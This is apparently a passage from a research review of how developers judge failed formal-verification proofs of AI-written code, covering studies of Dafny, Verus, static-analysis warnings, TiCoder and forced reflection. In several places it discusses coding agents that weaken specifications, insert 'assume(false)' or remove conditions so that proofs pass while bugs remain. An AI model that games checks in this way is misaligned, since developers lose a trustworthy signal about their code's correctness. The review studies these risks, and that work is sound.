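Adjudication is the least studied of the developer's three decisions. No published experiment appears to have given programmers a mix of real faults, over-strict specifications and missing proof hints in AI-written code, and recorded which they blamed. The nearest is a pilot study in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026). Six verification experts, most of them experienced users of the Java verifier KeY, had to correct a small flaw in the code or the specification in each of two versions of a program, which had about 40 lines of code and 50 lines of specification. The pilot compared how long the experts took with two interfaces. Since every task contained a flaw, the results can't show how often people try to fix a program that was already correct.

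*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) describes a controlled study in which master's students solved Dafny exercises with and without ChatGPT. The study covers their performance, prompting and trust in the model, which are close to adjudication but not the same. All the other evidence is indirect and comes from experts working on their own proofs and developers dealing with other kinds of warning.

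### Which response suits which cause

A developer can respond to a verifier failure in five ways, and each is sometimes right:

| Response | When it is right | What it does otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the code | The code breaks a condition the developer wants | Can break correct code |
| Change the specification | A condition is wrong, or a function's contract promises too little | Can remove the condition that exposed a bug |
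| Add a proof hint | Code and specification are right, but the solver lacks a step | Wastes effort |
| Retry, perhaps with more time | The solver was close to finishing | Wastes time |
| Relax or switch off the check | The developer doesn't need the guarantee, or is isolating the cause | Lets a fault through |

Adding a hint, such as an assertion or loop invariant, is the safest response for a developer who is unsure. Dafny checks these hints, so a mistaken one produces another failure and never a false pass. An `assume` statement is different because Dafny accepts it without proof. Relaxing a function's postcondition, by contrast, makes the function easier to prove whether or not the original condition was right.

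The hint a verifier needs can be hard to guess. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (Faria and Abreu, 2023) describes a test of a sorting routine on an array containing 9, 3, 6 and 9. To verify the test, Faria and Abreu had to add an assertion, just after creating the array, that it contained those values. A developer who didn't know this quirk would more naturally suspect the sorting code.

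Sometimes developers have to strengthen the specification to fix a failed proof. Leino and Wüstholz give the example of a method, `Fill`, that writes to an array and then calls itself. Dafny uses only the postcondition to determine what the inner call does, and the postcondition did not state that earlier elements would stay unchanged. The proof failed because the inner call might have overwritten the element just written. Adding the missing guarantee to the postcondition removed the error. A developer who tried to clear the error by weakening the specification would have moved away from the solution.

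Retrying a failed verification rarely helps. Leino and Wüstholz found that time-outs often result from missing proof steps, which a longer time limit seldom makes up for. In one of Faria and Abreu's proofs, rewriting a single step cut the verification time from about 20 seconds to less than one.

### How experts diagnose a failed proof

In *What's in a Proof?*, Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025) recorded the edits and verifier runs of eight experts at Microsoft Research. The experts worked on small tasks in F\* or Verus, two systems in which programmers write code and proofs together. Six of them maintain or helped design the system they used, but three attempts still ended without a complete solution.

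When a proof was going badly, the Verus users edited the specification, either to correct an error the proof had exposed or to simplify the proof. Jain and colleagues also cite a study of the proof assistant Coq in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications. Changing the specification after a failure is therefore normal expert practice. But these experts had written the specifications themselves and knew what each condition was for, whereas a vibe coder would be changing a specification that a model wrote to express the vibe coder's intent. The Verus tasks also came with correct code, so they provide no evidence about how well experts recognise failures caused by the code.

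Experts also switch off part of the check to find the cause of a failure. One participant described starting with `assume(false)` and later adding more precise assumptions. If the proof succeeds once a particular fact is assumed, the verifier was missing that fact. The `assume(false)` line, which produced a worthless proof in *DafnyBench*, is useful for diagnosis as long as somebody removes it afterwards.

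*More Programming Than Programming* (2022), a report on a university course, describes students who repeatedly commented out assertions and preconditions to run their Dafny programs, then restored them for verification. The students also struggled to tell which assertions Dafny could prove, which it could refute and which it could not decide. If a coding agent removed conditions in the same way, a developer who doesn't read the code might not notice if the agent failed to restore them.

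Constantly rerunning the verifier was associated with worse results. The Verus users who reran it the most completed three of their five sessions, while the other three sessions all succeeded. But people who are stuck have more reason to rerun the verifier, so the reruns may reflect difficulty rather than cause it.

Surveys suggest that the tools give people little help diagnosing failures. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, surveyed 31 users, 18 of whom had three years' experience or less. Of all respondents, 64.5% had trouble designing a proof strategy that the verifier would accept. When asked about other difficulties, they most often mentioned poor error messages and poor tool performance, with seven mentions each.

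*Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of tools that take a user's formal model of a security protocol and try to prove the protocol secure or find an attack. When a proof fails without revealing an attack, 11 of the 16 simplify the model, 11 add helper lemmas and 11 re-examine their modelling assumptions (they could choose several answers). Six give the tool more computing power or change its settings, and only one assumes the model is wrong and rewrites it.

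Even a concrete attack can be a false alarm if it exploits a mistake in the model that isn't in the real protocol. Of the 12 respondents who used Tamarin, one of the leading tools, 10 said they handled such cases by analysing the attack by hand, and 8 by correcting the model or specification. Nine of the 16 respondents complained that error messages gave no hint of how to fix the problem.

These answers describe what experts say they do, and the airline pilots in the engine-fire simulation showed that what people say they do can be far from what they actually do. The experts' habits also depend on skills that a vibe coder may lack, since simplifying a model or adding a lemma requires understanding what the proof is meant to establish. A vibe coder would more likely paste the error back into the chat. The seventh prediction, that developers who do this for months get worse at diagnosis, remains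 untested because none of these studies followed people over time.

### What developers do with other warnings

Static analysis tools check code for possible bugs without running it. Companies have used them on a large scale for years, so their use provides the closest field evidence of how developers treat alarms that are sometimes false. The comparison is loose because a static analysis warning usually points to a particular suspected bug, while a failed proof may not.

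*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an article from April 2018, lists six reasons why developers ignore warnings:

- The tool is slow or separate from their normal work.
- The warning doesn't lead to a clear action.
- They distrust the tool, for instance because of false alarms.
- The bug could happen in theory but doesn't in practice.
- The fix is too expensive or risky.
- They don't understand the warning.

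False alarms are only one reason developers leave warnings unfixed. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a bug-finding tool for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 of them (44%) and fixed 640 (16%). Many of the unfixed warnings pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to repair.

Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action on it, even if the warning was correct. It allowed up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review, when colleagues examine a proposed change, to be effective false positives, but allowed none from checks that stop the code from compiling.

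Developers can also mistake a correct warning for a false one. One Google check flagged calls that used a placeholder other than `%s` in a text-formatting function that accepts only `%s`. About once a week, a developer reported the warning as a mistake. The warning was right every time, and the reports stopped once Google changed the message to state that only `%s` would work. These developers trusted their own code over a correct tool, which is the opposite of a commission error. A vibe coder has less reason to trust the code over the tool because they have neither written nor read it.

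The timing of a report may matter as much as its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, from August 2019, describes two ways of deploying Infer, Facebook's bug-finding tool. At first Infer analysed the whole Android codebase every night, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to suitable developers, who fixed almost none. When Infer instead commented on new changes during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported. Both deployments used the same analysis and had the same false-positive rate, which the team put below 20%.

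Facebook's developers said that a report about old code made them switch from one problem to another, and that the old code often had nothing to do with their current work. But the two deployments also reported different bugs, since the nightly run covered old code and the review comments normally covered only problems that the change had introduced. Bugs that survive in old code tend to matter less. Google's developers called 74% of the issues flagged during compilation real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Some of Facebook's improvement probably came from showing developers bugs that mattered more.

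A verifier that runs while the agent works can report failures promptly, but it can't provide the fresh knowledge of the code that Facebook's developers also had. A vibe coder who sees a failure within seconds may still have to learn what the function does before judging the failure.

The sixth prediction was that repeated false alarms would lead developers to ignore or override later failures. Google's experience partly supports this. When Google showed FindBugs warnings in code review, developers lost confidence in the tool because of effective false positives, and the company dropped the integration in 2011. However, Facebook's fix rate was near zero even though most of the reports were correct. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied the settings developers use to suppress particular warnings and found that false positives accounted for only a minor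 share of suppressions. Many suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone will have to fix later. Developers evidently suppress correct warnings too, so they could still switch off a verifier's checks even if it raised few false alarms.

A verifier failure may also be harder to ignore than a warning. Google's C++ team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it turned new checks into errors that stopped the build. If an agent refuses to continue until the proof succeeds, a frustrated developer has to change something. Developers who distrust the verifier after repeated false alarms (the cry-wolf effect) would then relax the specification instead of ignoring the failure.

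### How developers respond to AI review comments

AI tools now write review comments on proposed code changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 such comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The strongest predictor that a comment would be marked as resolved was that it included a ready-made code change.

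Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112, developers explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 they said the AI was wrong. In another 114, they had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. Only about 7% of unresolved comments received any reply, so it is unknown why developers left the rest unresolved.

The deliberate choices resemble a failure under an over-strict specification, where the tool flags something the developer wants. Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) likewise attributed some incorrect AI feedback to a lack of unwritten project knowledge. A vibe coder should still be able to judge whether the flagged behaviour is wanted, since that depends on knowing what the software is for, but the error report has to describe the behaviour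 in those terms.

High resolution rates don't show that developers made the right repair. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the developer makes it reject negative numbers. The function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. Alenezi also built artificial code histories to test a crude rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. The rule wrongly marked comments as resolved in nearly three quarters of the versions that still had the problem. Alenezi designed the histories to expose such errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how common they are in real projects.

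The rates also vary widely between tools. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports a rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, while Alenezi cites 73.8% for a system at the manufacturer Beko. None of these rates, including the ones from GitHub, separates correct comments from incorrect ones, so the fifth prediction, that developers will often change correct code after a false alarm, remains unproven. The popularity of ready-made changes suggests how it could happen, since accepting an edit takes one click and is much faster than working out whether the code needed it.

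Automated comments may also steer reviewers' attention. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

### How much a failure reveals

How a developer should treat a failure depends on how often failures signal real faults. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, all with correct specifications, and 100 of the programs are faulty. The verifier fails all 100, but it also fails 180 of the 900 correct programs because they lack proof hints. Only 100 of the 280 failures, or about 36%, then signal real faults.

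| | Faulty programs | Correct programs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification fails | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Verification passes | 0 | 720 | 720 |

Only 100 of the 280 failures signal a real fault. The other 64% are false alarms, far above Google's 10% limit. A developer who always blamed the code would order changes to 180 correct programs, while always blaming the proof would mean dismissing 100 real bugs.

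Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows what drives it:

- odds of a fault after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of faulty programs ÷ failure rate of correct programs)
- = (10 ÷ 90) × (100% ÷ 20%) = 5 ÷ 9

Five faulty programs for every nine correct ones means that 5 in 14, or 36%, are faulty. In this example, a reported failure multiplies the odds of a fault by five. At the rates Wang, Chen and colleagues measured with Frama-C, it would multiply them by only about 1.4.

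Most agents try to clear a failure before the developer sees it, which changes the share again. The effect depends on what the agent edits. These figures are also invented:

| What the agent does first | Real faults still flagged | False alarms left | Share of failures that are real | Faulty programs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 180 | 36% | 0 |
| Adds hints that clear 150 false alarms | 100 | 30 | 77% | 0 |
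| Adds hints that clear 90 false alarms and correctly repairs 80 faulty programs | 20 | 90 | 18% | 0 |
| Adds hints that clear 90 false alarms and weakens the specifications of 80 faulty programs | 20 | 90 | 18% | 80 |

Adding hints makes the remaining failures more informative. Repairing code makes them less informative, because the real faults disappear faster than the false alarms, but the developer ends up with better software. The last two rows both have 890 passes and 110 failures, of which 20 are real, but in one row none of the passing programs is faulty, and in the other 9% are. A developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases apart without knowing which conditions the agent changed.

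Some systems edit the specification after a failure. In *SpecAgent* (2026), one AI agent reads the source code and the verifier's report, reasons about the cause and edits the proposed specifications. It repeats this until they pass or it runs out of attempts. This makes sense if the code is right and needs an accurate description, but if the code is wrong, the resulting specifications could describe the bug, like those that copied faults from the contest programs.

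*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns experts' diagnoses of failures into instructions for agents and adds an AI audit of whether the specification captures the request. After two targeted repairs, the results for all 164 HumanEval tasks passed the audit. With this approach, fewer failures reach the developer, but a model still judges whether the specification is right.

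### Is weakening the specification the tempting mistake?

Weakening a specification is sometimes the correct repair. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that wrote internal specifications as intermediate steps in proving existing code correct. An early rule prevented it from changing these specifications between rounds. One run stopped with 47 gaps in the proof, at least two of which could not be closed because the agent's specifications were false. One specification was false for *x* = 0 and *y* = *p* + 1 because its precondition did not require numbers to be in their standard form.

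A revised rule let the agent correct its internal specifications but not the code or the contracts that other software relies on. The verifier then accepted the agent's weaker version of an internal contract that had been too strong. This rule limits the damage from a bad edit, because the proof of the fixed contracts fails if an internal specification becomes too weak to support it. A small project may have no such fixed contracts, and then nothing else in the proof would show that somebody had deleted a condition the user needs.

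Replacing a bad condition can also be better than loosening it. For one problem that Agarwal and colleagues examined, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated specification that rejected correct solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct one that described the output more simply.

The evidence suggests that changing the specification is tempting. Experts do it when a proof is difficult, students comment out conditions to get their programs running, and some repair systems do it by design. We don't know how often the change is a mistake, because none of these studies counted the edits that weakened a specification or checked whether those edits hid a bug. There is also no evidence that developers weaken specifications more often than they change correct code.

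Vibe coders may most often make whichever mistake the agent proposes. They are likely to accept its edit to correct code after a false alarm, or its offer of a looser condition after a real fault. The looser condition is probably harder to catch later, because the program behaves exactly as it did before and the error message is gone.

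## Do tests, examples and counterexamples help developers judge better?

Developers may accept whatever edit the agent proposes because checking it looks like more work than it is worth. If so, an interface that makes checking easier should lead to better judgements. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). The participants were online workers solving mazes, so the results apply to programmers only by analogy.

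In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a route to it drawn on the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

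The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. The explanation helped only where checking the route took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that people were partly choosing how much to check.

A written route ("left, up, right" and so on) worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because readers still had to trace it through the maze. That may also be why English comments gave Kaufman's programmers no overall benefit.

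In the most effective version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, and software that can detect a wall crossing could reject the suggestion without human help. Software can't check a specification in the same way, because only the developer knows what the program is for. A programming tool therefore has to show the developer something that is easy to recognise as wrong, and a concrete input with its output is the obvious candidate.

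### Judging a test instead of a program

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that shows the developer small tests before it shows any code. It works like this:

1. The developer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
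3. The developer says whether a correct program should pass that test, or that the function need not handle the input at all. In a second version, the developer types in the right output.
4. TiCoder discards the candidates that disagree with the answer.
5. After a few rounds, the developer sees the remaining candidates and the approved tests.

One request was for a function that recognises lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. Some candidates accept `aa_bb_cc` and others don't, and the request doesn't make clear which is right. If the developer says the function should reject this string, every candidate that accepts it is removed.

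To choose a test, TiCoder scores each one by counting how many candidates pass and fail it, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits ten candidates five and five scores 1, and either answer from the developer removes half of them. A nine-to-one split scores 1/9.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Nine of them came from academia, though Lahiri later called the participants professional developers. Each programmer did three tasks, one under each condition. Each task started with five candidate programs, one of them correct, and the programmer had to say which, if any, was right.

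| | No tests | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

This is direct evidence about judging AI-written code, but not about judging specifications. It probably overstates TiCoder's benefit somewhat. Programmers who judged the tests correctly had only three or four candidates left to compare, and the researchers had chosen tests that each caught at least one faulty program. The correct program was also always among the five, which can't be guaranteed in practice. Still, TiCoder is meant to reduce the number of faulty programs people have to consider, and doubling the success rate is a large effect.

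Results from the two versions of TiCoder also bear on automation bias. In one task, the function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply an output said 3. So some of those who approved 0 may have been deferring to the tool, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have approved a proposed 3. But when another test wrongly expected a string with a capital letter to be accepted, everyone who judged it noticed the error. With about five people per task and version, the study is too small to show which pattern is typical.

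When a developer misjudges a test, TiCoder discards every correct candidate program. If a developer judged each test correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, TiCoder would keep the correct candidates in only about 77% of five-test sessions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to skip a test.

Their larger benchmark results don't reflect this problem because a reference program answered in the developer's place and was always correct. In this setup, one answer raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems from 67% to 82%. Four more answers added only about two percentage points.

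### After TiCoder

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that tests cover only some of a program's behaviour and that people can't easily judge certain outputs, such as statistics computed from a large data set. Their system translates the code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that steps can't be left out unnoticed, as they might be in a summary. A language model then compares this text with the original request, highlights lines that may conflict with the request, and attaches a question to each. The developer can accept a suggested change, keep the line or write a comment.

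Yuan and colleagues first examined nearly 400 bugs in code written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. About 82% were visible in the structured English. Nearly half of those arose because the request left something unsaid, for instance when the model filtered out records that a user would expect to keep. Most of the other visible bugs were small departures from the request, such as a missing step or a wrong value.

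On two benchmarks, the system raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark, and did better than TiCoder. In a user study, it also gave a better trade-off between checking time and correctness. These results are more encouraging than those of the experiment with English comments, perhaps because the developer gets a question about a particular line instead of a description of the whole program. But the highlighting acts as an alarm, so if the model overlooks a mismatch, the line stays unmarked and developers may assume the line is correct.

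### Watching the values change

A developer can also check code by watching what it does at each line. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built a Python editor that shows the values of variables beside the code and updates them after every edit (*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, 2023). Eight people used it, and nine others used the same editor with an ordinary "run" button. Most of the 17 were students.

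One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string and, if several pairs tied, to return the one that comes first alphabetically. All five AI suggestions were wrong. Three people without the live display accepted a suggestion that handled ties wrongly. One of them had relied partly on a code comment that wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically.

In the other task, on a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. Nobody with the display failed to judge the code in either task, but with so few people the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.206 for each task).

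How people found the fault is more informative. Five of the eight people with the display noticed it from the intermediate values, which showed two pairs with the same count. Only one person without the display found it that way. The display reduced mental load on the table task but not on the letter task, where much of the work was repairing the code.

However, the researchers had supplied an input that contained a tie. The faulty code would have displayed nothing unusual on a string without one. A live display makes it easier to examine a given input, but the developer still needs an input that reveals the fault. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to find one.

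### Asking about an output the specification permits

Weak specifications are hard to spot because the developer has to imagine a wrong result that would still satisfy them. A tool can do that part. For "return the largest number", suppose the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element:

1. The tool takes the input [5, 2, 10], for which the code returns 10.
2. It searches for a different result that also satisfies the specification, and finds 20.
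3. The developer sees a question: "For [5, 2, 10], the specification also allows 20. Is that acceptable?"
4. The developer says no, and the model adds the condition that the result must be in the list.
5. The tool searches again. For this input, only 10 now satisfies the specification.

The developer never has to read a formula. Without the last step, the model could add "the result is not 20" and leave 21 permitted.

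Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use this function to illustrate several faults, and each one has an example that would expose it:

| What the specification requires | Example to show the developer | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least as large as every element | Allows 20 for [5, 2, 10] | The result need not be in the list |
| In the list | Allows 2 for [5, 2, 10] | The result need not be the largest |
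| Both, and not negative | Rejects −2 for [−5, −2, −10] | The extra condition is a mistake |

The same approach works on formulas that are much harder to read. Kaufman and colleagues discuss a postcondition for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The postcondition skips all pairs with equal values, when it should only skip comparing an element with itself. So for the list [1, 1] and a threshold of 0.5, it rejects the right answer, "true". It also never checks the answer "false", so it allows "false" for every list. Two short questions about cases like these would expose both faults.

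No one appears to have tested such questions on developers, but there are reasons to expect them to help. Kaufman's think-aloud participants mostly looked for a breaking example when they already suspected a fault, and people in the robot games often drew uninformative routes. A tool that chooses the example would avoid both problems. And in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants usually recognised a defect once they had evidence that exposed it.

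### Where the revealing examples come from

The simplest source is a test with a known correct output. Lahiri describes a method that checks whether the specification accepts that output, then alters the output and calculates the percentage of altered versions that the specification rejects. For [5, 2, 10], the correct output is 10, and the altered outputs might be 2, 5, 9, 11 and 20. The half-specification rejects the first three and allows 11 and 20, so it scores 60%, while the full postcondition scores 100%. If all the altered outputs had been smaller than 10, the half-specification would also have scored 100%. The method needs no program, so a developer could use it before the model writes any code.

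Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 language models on 40 tasks and examined what better tests add. The handwritten tests exercised every branch of the reference programs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 32 faulty postconditions that passed these tests and were exposed only by automatically generated ones. They made up 9.6% of the model's postconditions that had passed the handwritten tests. To get wrong outputs, the researchers ran deliberately broken versions of the reference programs and used a trusted postcondition to decide which outputs were wrong. A vibe coder would have to supply that trusted postcondition. The models are old, so 9.6% is weak evidence of current error rates, but the result shows that tests can cover all the code and still miss faults in its specification.

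In Dafny, an ordinary test can check the specification directly. Suppose a test calls the largest-number function on [5, 2, 10] and asserts that the result is 10. Dafny tries to prove the assertion from the function's specification, without using its body. The half-specification guarantees only that the result is at least 10, so Dafny cannot prove the assertion, even if the code is correct.

Faria and colleagues used assertions of this kind in their Dafny experiments. They examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven of them, the code verified but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition.

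The tests still missed four faulty specifications. Three had preconditions that were too loose, and one had a postcondition that was too strict. The strict postcondition was for a function that finds a value in a list and may return any position where the value occurs. For the value 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], positions 0 and 3 are both correct, but the postcondition allowed only position 0.

A negative test, which is an assertion that Dafny should *not* be able to prove, catches this. Here the test asserts that the position is 0, which Dafny can prove only if the specification is too strict. With negative tests, Claude corrected all four specifications. However, Faria and colleagues had already found the four faults by comparing the specifications with expert ones. A developer without an expert version would have had to think of the negative tests unprompted. Faria and colleagues also studied seven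 students, but they measured how well a tool helped the students write annotations, not how well the students judged them.

A tool can also test a specification by altering the code. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs and found five weak specifications by manually inspecting some of the changed programs that still verified. The inspection is necessary because some changes don't affect what a program does.

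*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of that inspection with a search for an input on which the original and changed programs give different results. One function in its data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, yet the source benchmark labelled it strong. DafnyCert replaced the function's whole body with "return 0", which still verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0, which is plainly wrong.

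Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one result for some input. By this definition, 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) were weak. A weak specification may still be what the developer wants, such as one that lets a search function return either of two positions. Hand-assigned labels were unreliable. In one benchmark, 20 labels were wrong, 19 of them on weak specifications that people had labelled strong.

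A developer can therefore err by answering either "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Someone who learns that every such question points to a fault may start answering "not acceptable" by habit, which makes the specification too strict and causes false alarms on correct code.

After a bug fix, the developer can use the old code as an example to test the new specification. If the agent repaired a billing function that ignored refunds, and the old version passes the new specification, then the specification doesn't cover refunds. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions caught about one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, so this check would often show that the specification had missed the bug. A failed proof on the old code is weaker evidence that the specification covers the bug, because the proof may fail only because the verifier needs a hint. To confirm that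 the bug is covered, the developer needs an input on which the old code breaks the specification.

### Using a counterexample to adjudicate

A concrete input could also help after a verifier failure, when the developer doesn't know whether the cause is the code, the specification or a missing hint. Bounded model checking, which Yuan and colleagues use, can search for such an input. It explores all of a program's runs up to a set limit and, if any run breaks the specification, returns the input and path for that run. The developer can then judge whether the program's output for that input is right.

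If the output is wrong, the code needs to change. For example, the code that starts from 0 returns 0 for [−7, −2, −5], and 0 is not in the list. If the output is right, the specification needs to change. Correct code returns −2 for the same list, but a specification that requires a result "strictly larger than every element" rejects it. A developer might also say that the input should never occur, in which case the precondition may need to change.

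If a proof fails only because a loop invariant is missing, no input makes the code violate its specification. A search that finds no violation therefore makes a missing hint a more likely cause of the failure, though it can't rule out a fault beyond the search limit.

This would turn much of adjudication into the kind of judgement that TiCoder's users made fairly well. That claim is an inference from how the tools work, since nobody seems to have measured whether developers who see a counterexample choose the right repair more often.

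### What the developer still has to know

All of these designs depend on the developer recognising the right answer. One of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks is to find the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 wrote postconditions that also counted repeated digits. A developer who had forgotten that the request said "letter" could easily approve an example that treated "11" as a run. For a tax calculation or a statistical estimate, the developer may not know what the output should be.

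Examples also miss any case that neither the developer nor the model comes up with. TiCoder can only choose tests on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate ignores refunds, they all return the same total for a refund, so the refund test scores 0 and the developer is unlikely to see it. Proofs also failed to reveal nine of the wrong specifications in *AuXSpec*, because each proof only compared the specification with a runnable version that contained the same mistake. The reviewer who found these nine read the original descriptions without any AI help and had to back each reported error with a test case that exposed it.

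Questions about a single function may also fail to reveal the most common fault in *SWE-Proof*, which is missing behaviour elsewhere in the program. Every output the questions show could be right even when that behaviour is missing.

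## Do forced reflection, fewer prompts and planted errors keep developers checking?

A well-chosen example doesn't help a developer who clicks past it. Some designs therefore change when a question appears, how often it appears, or how people learn that the tool can be wrong, while keeping the question's content the same. Nearly all the evidence for these designs comes from other tasks. The closest studies of software work covered permission prompts and code completion, and none involved a verifier.

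### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs used in hospitals, interrupt a person's snap judgement at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on AI-assisted decisions in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

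In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for the meals that the AI got wrong:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
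| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection had an effect of 0.66 standard deviations on right answers and 0.36 on following the AI, where 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect. Participants still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. Participants also had to choose the best replacement, and on that stricter test forced reflection raised right answers only from 3% to 9% and did not significantly reduce the share who followed the AI.

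Over all the meals, forced reflection made almost no difference, with participants picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. The averages therefore imply that they did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. If those rates held for any AI, forced reflection would reduce the total number of right answers when the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because the loss when the AI was right is too small to be sure of. But it suggests that forcing a developer to reflect makes more sense for specifications of repository issues, where faults are common, than for short textbook functions, unless a missed fault would do serious harm.

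Participants disliked the forcing versions less than the paper's abstract suggests. They rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. However, the people who most liked and trusted the version they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user preference could easily pick the less safe one.

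A gentler approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and less still with a full one. A full explanation of a path is easy to check, like the drawn routes in the maze experiments, and a tool that has found a counterexample should probably show all of it.

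Forced reflection also seems to depend on people believing that they can solve the problem. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong reports that participants in the 2025 experiments engaged with the reflection when they felt able to reason alone and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. A vibe coder facing a formula in unfamiliar notation is likely to rely on the suggestion too. De Jong adds that most experiments lasted a single session, so with repeated use people may learn to click through reflective questions as they do with other repeated warnings.

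Forced reflection can stop people from deferring to a machine, but it doesn't give them examples they failed to think of. Nobody appears to have tested it on programmers approving specifications, though two experiments come close. TiCoder's users did no better when they had to supply a function's output than when they judged a proposed one. In the robot game, having to draw routes before giving a verdict did not clearly help people.

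Forced reflection might be more useful for catching missing conditions, which neither experiment tested. Before showing the specification of the billing function, a tool could ask the developer to list everything that affects the total. A developer who listed refunds would then have a reason to look for them in the specification, but the exercise wouldn't help one who forgot refunds to notice that they were missing.

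### Fewer requests for approval

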